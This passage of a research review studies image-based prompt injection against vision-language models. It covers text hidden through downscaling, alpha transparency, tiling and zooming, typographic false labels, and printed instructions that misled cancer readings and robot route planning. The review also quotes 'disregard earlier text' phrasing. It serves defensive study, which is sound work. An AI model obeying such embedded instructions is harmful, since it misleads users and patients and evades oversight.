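| Model | 64 × 64 (β = 8) | 128 × 128 (β = 4) | 224 × 224 (β = 2.3) | 336 × 336 (β = 1.5) |
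|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% | 6.85% | 5.60% |

The four models have similar rates at 64 pixels but differ considerably at 128, where Claude's rate is more than four times Gemini's. An existing image generator without the researchers' extra training averaged 41.08% at 64 pixels, so much of the effect doesn't depend on their method. Instructions to disregard earlier text generally came through best, while strings that imitate control codes were less reliable.

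The hidden text probably sits in the coarse structure of these images, as the dog does in *Resolution Attack*. The main test used Lanczos scaling, but in a separate experiment on defences, area averaging barely changed the success rate. An attack that relied on a few sampled pixels should have succeeded much less often.

Zhao and colleagues call the extreme reduction to 64 pixels a stress test and don't assume that deployed models do it. Under the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, a 512-pixel image would reach Claude or GPT-6 Astra at its original size. A 64-pixel square also covers only four tokens on a model with 32-pixel tokens, the size that *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) gives for GPT and Qwen. In the experiment on defences, Zhao and colleagues enlarged the shrunken image back to 512 pixels before the model received it, but their description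 of the main test doesn't mention this step. Enlarging the image could matter a good deal, since a real pipeline that makes thumbnails may not do it.

An attack counts as a failure if the model couldn't read the text after shrinking, or if it had already read the text at full size. In the second case, the injection reached the model without needing scaling. The share of images whose text the models could read at 64 pixels may therefore be higher than 58.75%. For the same reason, the 5.60% doesn't show that models rarely read the text at 336 pixels.

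The measured success rate also depends heavily on how strictly the judge matches the text. On 70 undefended attack images from the defence experiment, which used the smaller model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the success rate was 61.4% with a lenient judge and 15.7% with one that required an exact match. These figures aren't comparable with the main results, but they suggest how much the judge alone can change a reported success rate.

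Zhao and colleagues say they didn't test whether people can see the text. *SemVink* gives some reason to think people often could, at least if they looked at the picture from a distance or as a thumbnail.

### Perception and action in a web agent

In the main test, the models only had to report the hidden text. To see whether they would act on it, Zhao and colleagues placed the images one at a time in a web page and had GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash operate the page as agents. The page contained ordinary form controls and ten elements representing an attacker's controls. The researchers counted an instruction as perceived if the agent spelled out the text in its recorded reasoning or final answer. They counted behaviour as harmful if the agent used one of the attacker's elements or typed in the attacker's text.

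| | Gemini-3-Flash, baseline | Gemini-3-Flash, new images | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived the instruction | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Harmful behaviour | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

Zhao and colleagues don't define the baseline for this test. It presumably consisted of images that another generator made with the same hidden text, since Gemini spelled out the instruction in more than a third of the baseline runs.

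The models perceived the instruction about twice as often, but still behaved harmfully in only about 4% of runs. If each figure covers all 300 cases, harmful runs rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When the models explicitly stated the instruction, Gemini acted on it in about 6% of runs and GPT-4o in about 12%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the instruction had some influence but did not reliably hijack the models, which seems right.

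Even these rates are probably too high for ordinary browsing, because the task told the agents to identify hidden text in the image and then use the page's controls. An agent booking a flight has no reason to look for faint words in a photograph.

The web-agent test may also have little to do with scaling. The page displayed each image at its full 512 pixels in a 1,920 × 1,080 window, and the perception measure didn't require the agent to miss the text at any size. The models' own pipelines may have shrunk the screenshots, but probably not by much. If OpenAI applied the tile rule it documents for GPT-4.1, the image would have been about 364 pixels wide. In the main test, success at 336 pixels averaged 5.60%. The prompt to look for hidden text is a more likely explanation for the high perception rates than downscaling.

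The weak effect on behaviour is consistent with *Repeat-After-Me* (Meta, September 2026), which reports that existing image-borne injections are much less effective than text-borne ones at getting frontier commercial VLMs to do material harm. One reason is that harm often requires a long, exact output, such as a valid tool call with the right arguments. The paper introduces a new attack aimed at this problem, so VLMs may become more likely to act on the injected text they read.

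### Why the two VLM studies seem to disagree

The success rates of about 90% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.60% across four models come from experiments that had little in common, so they do not necessarily conflict.

| | Zeeshan and Satti | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 20 | 300 |
| Original size | large, such as 4,368 × 4,368 | 512 × 512 |
| Size after shrinking | not stated | 64, 128, 224 or 336 pixels square |
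| Who shrank the images | apparently the researchers | the researchers |
| Images tuned on the tested model | yes | no |
| Success | attacker's goal reached, loosely defined | text missed at 512 pixels and reported after shrinking |

Different success criteria account for much of the gap. Zeeshan and Satti could count any changed answer as a success, while Zhao and colleagues required the model to report particular words at one image size and miss them at another. Tuning each image against the model being tested also raises the success rate, sometimes by a lot.

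Image size matters, but neither study isolates its effect. Shrinking by a factor of 4 leaves a 4,368-pixel image with 1,092 pixels on a side, enough for several lines of legible text, but leaves a 512-pixel image with only 128. Zhao and colleagues always started from 512 pixels, so a lower scaling ratio always meant a larger final image, and their results can't separate the two effects. The low rates at 224 and 336 pixels are therefore weak evidence that an attack would fail on a large upload that a pipeline shrinks to 1,000 pixels or more.

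In both studies, the researchers seem to have shrunk the images themselves, so the results test the model, not the vendor's preprocessing. According to *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), fine patterns designed for a generic resize often arrive distorted at models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. When Trail of Bits attacked Google's Gemini products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the products' own pipelines scaled the images.

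None of these studies combines large starting images, downscaling by the vendor's pipeline, a full-size control, and a record of both what people notice and what the model does. A laboratory test that combined them would be more informative.

The experiments also leave out the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4. GPT-6 Astra's full-size default avoids OpenAI's own downscaling in most cases, but an application that makes thumbnails first could still expose the model to the attack. A model that reads better may recover more text from a tiny image, but it may also read the same text at full size, which would count as a failed attack under Zhao and colleagues' criterion.

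## Experiments on cropping, tiling and file decoding

File decoding, cropping, tiling and zooming can give a person and a model different pictures, just as downscaling can, but researchers have studied them much less as attacks.

| Step | How the two views can separate | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding transparency | The viewer's software blends transparent pixels with a background, while the pipeline discards the transparency | Attacks on VLMs from 2024 and 2025 |
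| Decoding orientation | The viewer's software turns the picture upright, while the pipeline leaves it sideways | Accuracy tests and accidents |
| Centre crop | The person sees the edges of the picture, while the model doesn't receive them | Little beyond software faults |
| Tiling | A tile boundary splits an object or word that the person sees whole | Accuracy tests, mostly on older models |
| Zooming by an agent | The model receives an enlarged region without its surroundings | Accuracy tests |

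The clearest evidence of attacks concerns transparency, but none of it covers a current model. There appears to be no study of attacks on current VLMs that use orientation tags or tile boundaries. It is less clear whether one exists for centre crops or zoom tools. Most evidence on these steps concerns ordinary accuracy loss, which suggests where a model is weak but not whether an attacker could reliably cause a chosen error.

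### Transparency

A file with transparency stores a value α for each pixel, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Together, these values form the alpha channel. Viewing software blends each pixel with whatever background it uses:

displayed colour = α × stored colour + (1 − α) × background colour

A black pixel (brightness 0) with an opacity (alpha) of 0.2 looks light grey (204 out of 255) on a white page. If the pipeline discards the alpha channel, the model receives the stored colour, solid black. An attacker who controls each pixel's colour and alpha can therefore show a person one picture and give the model an unrelated one.

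This attack doesn't depend on downscaling, so hidden words can reach the model large and sharp. But it works only if the pipeline discards the alpha channel and the person views the file on roughly the background the attacker expected. It is also limited to greyscale pictures, because a pixel's single alpha value can't change the pixel's balance of red, green and blue.

In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) examined how 80 open-source and 20 commercial image-recognition models handle the alpha channel. Most discard it, except Google's Bard chatbot and Cloud Vision API, which put a background colour behind transparent pixels. Xia and Chen report a 100% success rate in tests with 6,500 attack images, and all 20 people in their user study mistook the attack images for the harmless pictures. That rate can't hold for every system, because a service that used the same background as the viewer's software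 would give the model the picture the person sees.

Noever and McKee had already tried hidden instructions on a VLM in *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024). They gave GPT-4 Vision a picture that looked like a portrait of Thomas Edison. Its hidden layer contained an instruction to tell a joke about Tesla cars instead of describing Edison, and the model did so. In another example, a person saw a rising share price while the model described a falling one. But GPT-4 refused a request to write a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. These are single demonstrations with no success rates.

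*Transparency Attacks* (2024) introduced the group's first version of the attack. Bard mostly resisted it, but by February 2024 Gemini was describing the hidden picture. Bard's unusual handling of transparency may explain the difference.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to video. They tested 6,660 altered videos on Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos with labels. The hidden video's label came first in 71.56% of cases and was in the top five in 90.68%. The label of the video that people would see came first in 0.06%. The attack clearly worked, but not every time, which contradicts their claim of 100% success in every experiment. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they show three successful examples but give no success rate.

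The mismatch arises before the model receives anything, so Noever and McKee seem wrong to argue that a fix would require retraining models and changing their architecture. Software can blend the picture with a background colour first, as Yi and colleagues suggest, but the right colour is hard to choose. Yi and colleagues found black, grey and white backgrounds among common video players, and Noever and McKee note that a hidden layer can become visible when a person switches from a light theme to a dark one.

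None of these studies measures how often a VLM follows an instruction hidden in this way. They also predate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, whose handling of transparent pixels is undocumented.

### Orientation tags

Developers easily overlook the tag that tells software to turn a sideways photo upright. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) checked the code of five models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photos and found that four ignored the tag. Turning three of every twelve photos sideways lowered the models' scores for locating the cameras by 0.03 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

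Researchers also make the mistake of ignoring orientation tags. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an audit in which 121 of 726 test images (17%) had a tag specifying a rotation or flip. The team had ignored these tags in its early experiments, which affected 7% to 28% of the images in each.

VLMs may fail to identify which way a sideways picture has been turned. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) showed models photos at four orientations and asked how far each had been rotated. On a set of 50 photos, GPT-5 identified all the upright ones and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% of those turned a quarter turn to the left and 59% of those turned a quarter turn to the right. The last two figures average 50%, the score expected from a model that can tell a photo is sideways but guesses the direction. People scored at least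 97% at every orientation. The test measured only whether models could name the rotation, not how well they could read a sideways page.

Orientation is probably less useful to an attacker than transparency, because the person and the model receive the same content and rotation can't completely hide a message. Rotation could make words harder to read in one view or confuse directions on a map or chart, but neither effect seems to have been tested as an attack on VLMs.

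### Centre crops

Some pipelines shrink a picture and then keep only a square from the middle. For the 3,024 × 4,032 letter from the first section, this would discard a quarter of the page, in strips 504 source pixels high at the top and bottom. Those strips could easily contain a letterhead or signature.

According to their published resizing rules, Anthropic and OpenAI shrink or pad images and don't crop them. Cropping is more likely to happen in an application's code or in a separate safety filter. If a filter crops an image and the VLM behind it doesn't, the VLM receives edges that the filter didn't check.

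*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes the nearest measured example, a cropping bug in a program that reads handwritten prescriptions. The program cut out each line with an upright rectangle before reading it. On sloping lines the rectangle was mostly empty, and the OCR software read at least one prescription line as blank. Correcting the crop raised the number of drug names recoverable from the OCR text from 14 of 45 to 34 of 45. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers designed the analysis after inspecting the photographs. The example does show that a faulty crop can be mistaken for a weak model, since the complete system had found none of the 45 names before the correction.

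### Tile boundaries

In *HiRes-LLaVA*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured how accuracy changes when a tile boundary runs through an object. They placed words, numbers, shapes and pictures on blank images that the models cut into four tiles, then asked multiple-choice questions about them. Three existing VLMs scored 57% to 59% when the item lay on a boundary and 63% to 68% when it lay in the middle of a tile. In a separate example, a boundary ran through the number 1.14 and the VLM Monkey read it as 1.4.

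*Mini-Monkey* (2024) calls this problem the "semantic sawtooth effect" and reports that it is more evident in small models. The effect can be much larger in object detectors, which locate items in a picture. In *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (2026), a detector that processed circuit board images as separate tiles found 83.2% of the defects more than 32 pixels from a tile edge but only 26.1% of those within 16 pixels. The tiles didn't overlap, and the software often discarded the weak partial detections on either side of an edge.

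The encoder divides each tile into much smaller patches. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) found that four of five VLMs read a number better when a vertical patch boundary ran through it than when the number lay in the middle of a patch. A tester therefore can't assume that a split word is always harder to read.

The VLM measurements come from models that are two years old. Some current models may process a whole image as one grid of patches, in which case tile boundaries would matter mainly when the application itself splits the image. An attacker can influence where boundaries fall because they depend on the image's dimensions. But to cause a chosen misreading, the split would have to produce one particular wrong word, and the model may also receive an overview of the image that shows the correct word.

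Tiling also causes the timing leak that Hadad and Guri studied on local VLMs. Square images took about 2.3 times as long to process as images with one side twice as long as the other, because they produced more tiles. That difference was enough to tell the two shapes apart in every case, though the test used only synthetic images.

### Zooming in

Many agents can enlarge part of an image, and the extra detail usually helps. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) used 601 questions to compare models' accuracy on whole photos and on the same photos cut into four or nine tiles. Tiling raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points for Claude Haiku, 11.1 for Claude Sonnet, 12.0 for Gemini Flash-Lite and 12.5 for Gemini Flash.

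Avoiding the vendor's downscaling explains only part of the gain from tiling. On 304 of the questions, Claude already received the photo at full size, and tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. The researchers think tiles also help because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo.

The same is presumably true of an attacker's text. A model might overlook tiny text in a whole photo but read it clearly once an agent enlarges the corner containing it. The person would still see the whole photo, with the text still tiny. A security test that submits only whole images would miss this.

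A close-up can also mislead a model without any attacker. *LookWise* (2026) describes a model that was asked what is prohibited when driving on the street in a photo. Given only the whole photo, the model correctly answered "speeding". When it also received a close-up of a sign with the words "SLOW DOWN!", it answered "slow down", probably because the close-up drew too much attention to the sign. This is only one error, but an attacker could use the same shift in attention to make an injection more effective.

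### Inferring a hidden pipeline from a model's answers

An attacker may need to know a pipeline's settings before exploiting it. *Steal the Patch Size* (July 2026) shows that outsiders can use a model's text answers alone to estimate the encoder's patch size and infer whether the pipeline resizes every image to one fixed size. The researchers sent ordinary image queries and looked for regular patterns in the model's mistakes.

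| Model | Input size | Inferred patch size, in pixels | Settings public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 30B | varies with the image | 16 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | varies with the image | 14 | yes |
| Claude 3.7 and 4.5 | varies with the image | 14 | not fully |
| GPT-4.1-mini | varies with the image | 16 | not fully |
| GPT-4o | fixed at 512 × 512 | 16 | not fully |

The Qwen results match the models' public settings. The method also identified the correct input size, 448 pixels, for the open model InternVL 3.5. The results for the closed models can't be fully checked, but they are consistent with what the vendors publish. Anthropic counts 28-pixel blocks, exactly twice the inferred 14, and OpenAI counts 512-pixel squares for older models. The researchers estimate that a basic run costs between $10 and $50, so price would not deter many attackers.

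They then tested whether the knowledge was useful. They slightly changed the pixels of 1,000 photos so that a model would describe an object of the attacker's choice, such as a different animal. An attack counted as a success if another model judged that the description matched the chosen object and not the real one.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without knowledge of either pipeline | 78.5% | 13.5% |
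| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Knowing the pipelines raised success on the intended model by 8 points for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude. It also made the images more selective. Images aimed at Claude still fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as Claude, although the researchers say that aiming at Claude "flips the dominance". Each targeted version was also designed to fail on the other model, so the results don't isolate the effect of knowing the pipelines.

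In this experiment, the choice of model mattered far more than what the attacker knew about the pipeline. Claude 3.7 remained hard to fool even when the attacker had this knowledge, while GPT-4o was easy to fool without it. The attack changed only what the models reported seeing and didn't deliver instructions, so the figures can't be used to predict the success of a prompt injection.

The method assumes that the pipeline does not crop out any part of the image. The researchers say that an attacker can check this from the model's answers, but that the method may give no result for systems that choose crops based on the image's content, combine several scales or resize at random. An agent that decides where to zoom also chooses crops based on content, so its pipeline may be harder to infer.

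## Experiments on misleading or instructing text inside images

Typographic attacks can work even when nothing is hidden and the preprocessing pipeline works as intended, because the model gives too much weight to text in an image. Some attacks use a false label to make the model name the wrong object, while typographic injection uses an instruction that the model follows. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, draws the same distinction. The distinction matters for testing because GPT-4o did very well against false labels in one study and very badly against instructions in another.

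### Why a written word can outweigh an object

Many VLMs take their vision encoder from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, or from one of its relatives. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. During training, CLIP receives hundreds of millions of pictures from the web with their captions, and the training adjusts both encoders until a picture and its own caption have similar vectors. To classify a photo, software compares the photo's vector x with the vector t of each possible label and picks the label with the highest similarity:

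similarity = (x · t) / (‖x‖ × ‖t‖)

This procedure has no step that distinguishes a picture of a dog from a picture of the word "dog". If captions for both tend to mention dogs, the vectors for both pictures end up near the same label.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that one of CLIP's artificial neurons responded to photos of spiders, to the comic-book character Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". They also stuck handwritten labels on household objects, and this often changed how CLIP classified them. OpenAI noted at the time that this attack requires only pen and paper.

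Goh and colleagues measured how often this works by printing a word eight times over each of 1,000 photos. The best attacks changed the model's answer to the chosen label 97% of the time while altering about 7% of the pixels. Other text worked much less often, with "shark" producing the label "great white shark" in 62.2% of photos and a string of dollar signs producing "piggy bank" in 36.4%.

Training data plausibly explains why CLIP responds to text in images. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, a widely used public training set. They found text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or about 30% when allowing for recognition errors. For images such as book covers and posters, a model can match the image to its caption by recognizing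 the text alone.

Lin and colleagues also erased the text from images, which lowered the average similarity to the captions from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing text-shaped areas in random places lowered it only to 0.326. Their evidence for a cause comes from models they trained themselves. Those trained on captions that repeat the words in the image became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to recognise other things. LAION's makers also used CLIP's similarity scores to decide which images to keep, so a model that favours text influenced the training data for later models.

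### False labels on real objects

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested false labels on 1,162 photos of everyday objects. Each photo shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. A second version of each photo covers the word, and a third replaces the handwriting with digital type. The model has to choose between the object and the word on the note, so guessing would score 50%.

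Across 99 CLIP-style models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with the handwritten word and 36 with the digital one. The results for models that answer in text varied much more:

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder used in LLaVA, alone | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
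| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

The encoder in the first row, used on its own, chose the word on the note about two-thirds of the time. All three LLaVA models use that encoder, but the one with the largest language model made far fewer mistakes. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that larger language models read text in images better, so a model can read text well without being easily fooled by a false label. Larger models did not always do better, though. Gemma 3 did slightly worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lost 28 points.

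Training data also had a large effect. One encoder design scored 88.7% under attack after training on an unfiltered web collection, but 71.2% after training on the part that OpenAI's CLIP had rated highly. This fits the feedback loop that Lin and colleagues describe. Larger sticky notes fooled models more often, and encoders with smaller patches were fooled more often, perhaps because small patches make letters easier to resolve.

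The two-answer format probably exaggerates the problem, because it puts the attacker's word in the question and gives the model no way to answer "a clock next to a note that says taxi". All the words were in English, and the best models tested are now well behind the leading ones.

False text can do more harm when the picture is hard to interpret. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added misleading text to 100 clips of surgical video. When the text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for o4-mini (at its high setting). They call this prompt injection, but in their closer study of bleeding the text stated a false finding, so it worked more like a false label than an instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) examines the same weakness in household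 robots, using printed stickers as false labels.

### Orders printed in medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four VLMs to describe 18 medical images of confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They injected text instructing the models to report that the organ looked healthy. A physician then checked whether each answer missed the cancer.

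| Model | Cancers missed, no injection | Cancers missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The right-hand column combines results from orders typed in the prompt, printed in the image, or printed in an earlier image in the same conversation. The last method did the least harm overall. The column therefore doesn't measure typographic injection alone, although the printed order by itself harmed most of the models.

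GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points to false labels on SCAM. This is only roughly comparable with the tumour result, because the two studies used different versions of the model and a tumour is much harder to recognise than a clock. Still, a hospital would have had no reason to expect the tumour result from a good SCAM score.

Clusmann and colleagues also tested two less visible versions of the instruction, one in dark grey on black and one in tiny type. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, both were about as harmful as large, high-contrast text. For the Claude models, the low-contrast version was much less harmful. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers instead of 69%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% instead of 58%. The 14% is lower than Claude 3 Opus's miss rate without any injection, which suggests that chance can strongly affect results from 18 images.

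It isn't clear why the faint text worked less well on Claude. The models may have been unable to read it, or they may have read it and refused to follow it, and both count as failed attacks here. Clusmann and colleagues describe the faint and tiny text as not obvious to human observers, but they did not test this with people.

The surgical study showed more clearly that small text was less effective. On ten clips with visible bleeding, a prominent false caption reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%, while small red text reduced it to 87%. Small text also did less harm than the caption to the other three models. But Zhang and colleagues found that o4-mini did equally badly, at 50%, when the false finding was disguised as ordinary device information.

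### The same request as text and as a picture

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) measured the effect of type size more systematically. The study submitted 1,000 harmful requests, most of them written to get around a model's safety training, each as text and as an image of that text. The images were 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, with black type on white in twelve sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o, acting as judge, found anything in the answer that could help with the harmful request.

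| Type size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 pixels | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Ordinary text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

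Attack success rises steeply as type size increases from 6 to 10 pixels, then stays roughly level once the model can read the text. Among readable sizes, success depends far more on the model than on the type size.

In these tests, putting a request in a picture instead of text made attacks on GPT-4o about a fifth as successful and attacks on Claude about half as successful, while Qwen was equally vulnerable either way. People often assume that pictures instead help requests get past safety training. For GPT-4o, more than half of the gap comes from one type of request, which contains machine-generated strings of odd characters. These requests worked 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as pictures, perhaps because the strings depend on exact characters that get lost when a model reads them from an image. The success rate for requests produced by a method called TAP fell less, from 71.2% to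 38.4%.

In these tests, the attacker was the user, who sent the image and told the model to follow the instructions in it. The figures therefore don't measure how often an assistant would obey instructions in a stranger's image. Balakrishnan and colleagues had also turned off the extra safety filters on the three commercial models.

They then altered the 20-pixel pictures in nine ways. The table gives six of them.

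| Change to the picture | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Contrast halved | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Rotated 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Rotated 90° | 4.8% | 9.2% | 39.9% | 18.2% |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0% | 3.2% | 44.6% | 28.7% |

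Small differences in this table mean little, since unaltered 20-pixel pictures succeeded against Qwen 48.2% of the time in the first experiment and 43.4% in this one. Rotation clearly matters, however. It cut the success rate against Claude by about half, much as it did against Mistral, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe Claude as less affected. A pipeline that ignores a photo's orientation tag might therefore weaken an injection by accident, but it wouldn't stop one reliably.

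### Whether embedding distance predicts success

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a measure that could predict success without running the attack. They used two embedding models, which turn text and pictures into comparable vectors as CLIP does. For each request, they measured the distance d between the vector of the text and the vector of its picture, with both scaled to length 1. This is the similarity formula from earlier in another form, because

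d² = 2 − 2 × similarity

A smaller distance means that the embedding model represents the picture as more similar to the text it contains. As type size grew, the distance shrank and attack success rose. The correlation between distance and attack success was −0.71 to −0.80 with the embedding model JinaCLIP and −0.81 to −0.93 with Qwen3-VL-Embedding, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Across the altered pictures, seven of the eight correlations were statistically significant, and the eighth fell just short.

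The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each type-size correlation uses only twelve averages, and the unreadable 6-pixel type probably accounts for much of the pattern. JinaCLIP's distance kept shrinking, from 1.19 to 1.09, as type size increased from 10 to 28 pixels, but success did not rise to match.

Distance also did not reliably predict which requests would work. The type with the smallest average distance (1.07) never succeeded against GPT-4o when shown as an image, while the TAP requests, at 1.12, succeeded 38.4% of the time. It also can't explain why the same images worked on Mistral about ten times as often as on GPT-4o. Distance does seem to measure legibility fairly well, which could help a defender decide which images to inspect more closely.

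### Two layers of text, of which models read one

In most of these experiments, the person and the model could read the same words, but in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) studied images in which they read different ones. Each of the 300 images has two texts in the same place, one formed by thin, sharp outlines and the other by soft shading. In the title example, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

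Ten people and six recent models, two each from the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude families, transcribed the images at two sizes. A transcription counted as correct only if all of the text was right.

| Text and image size | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined text, 512 × 512 | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| Shaded text, 512 × 512 | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| Outlined text, 64 × 64 | 0% | 0% |
| Shaded text, 64 × 64 | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

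At full size, people read both texts correctly in 96.0% of images, while the models read almost none of the shaded text. A prompt that explained the two layers and how to separate them barely helped, and mainly made some models invent a second text. With this prompt, for example, Gemini 3.6 Flash returned an average of 1.87 texts per image but got the shaded one right only 0.7% of the time.

When the image is shrunk, the models read the shading they had missed instead of the thin outlines, because the outlines disappear and the shading becomes easy to read. The hidden pictures in *Resolution Attack* and *SemVink* behave similarly.

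None of these texts was an instruction, so the experiment measures only reading. It does expose a problem for safety filters, because a filter that reads the full-size image and a model that receives a thumbnail could get entirely different words from the same upload, even if both transcribe their versions correctly. A person could see both texts and wrongly assume that the model had too.

The researchers tested only one style of lettering and two sizes, and they don't know where between 64 and 512 pixels the switch happens.

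### Printed text in front of a camera

For a robot or a phone camera, the attacker can put the words in the scene itself. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, displayed instructions on objects such as paper bags and posters near a small camera-equipped vehicle. Six VLMs took turns planning the vehicle's route. Overall, the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, but the conditions made a large difference:

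| Condition | Lowest and highest success rate across the six models |
|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 81–99% |
| 3 metres away | 50–89% |
| 5 metres away | 5–36% |
| Seen straight on | 67–99% |
| Seen at 45° | 53–82% |
| Seen at 60° | 3–31% |
| At night | 55–97% |
| Blurred by rough ground | 25–55% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle, which is true up to about 45° but not at 60°. Distance protects a moving vehicle less than one would expect from the table, since the text appears larger as the vehicle approaches. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they tested in fairly controlled surroundings. The models they tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

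Printed text can also do harm without changing a model's answer. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) used printed text to make VLMs for robots reason at length, which slowed their responses by a factor of up to 4.74.

### Which text survives preprocessing

Downscaling divides the height of the type by the scaling ratio β. Suppose the photographed letter from the first section has a line of type at the bottom that is 24 pixels high. If the page fills the frame, the line is in roughly 5-point print, smaller than most footnotes. After downscaling, the type would be 2 pixels high for LLaVA v1.5, 7.5 for Claude's standard tier, 13 for its high-resolution tier and 24 for GPT-6 Astra at its default setting.

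In *Reading Between the Pixels*, models began to read text reliably at about 8 to 10 pixels. By that measure, the line would be illegible to LLaVA, borderline for Claude's standard tier and easy for the other two to read. This is only a rough guide, because the study used clean black type, which is easier to read than a photographed page, and GPT-4o may have received its images at a reduced size.

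Large faint words can survive a reduction that destroys small faint ones, because thin strokes lose contrast when an image is shrunk. If a white page with a black stroke one pixel wide is shrunk by a factor of 4 with area averaging, each new pixel on the stroke blends one black column with three white ones. Its brightness is 191 out of 255, so the stroke keeps only a quarter of its contrast. Black text can still be readable after that loss, but a stroke only 20 levels darker than its background would end up 5 levels darker, and JPEG compression might then remove it. A stroke wide enough to fill the whole block of averaged pixels keeps all of its contrast.

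The cancer study suggests that quite small text can survive downscaling. The images containing the printed instruction measured 4,457 × 2,846 pixels. If OpenAI applied the tile rule it documents for older models, GPT-4o received them at about 1,203 × 768, a β of 3.7. The tiny and faint instructions were still about as harmful as the large, clear one.

GPT-6 Astra receives images at full size by default. This protects against image-scaling attacks that exploit OpenAI's resizing step, but it also lets through small text that an older pipeline would have erased.

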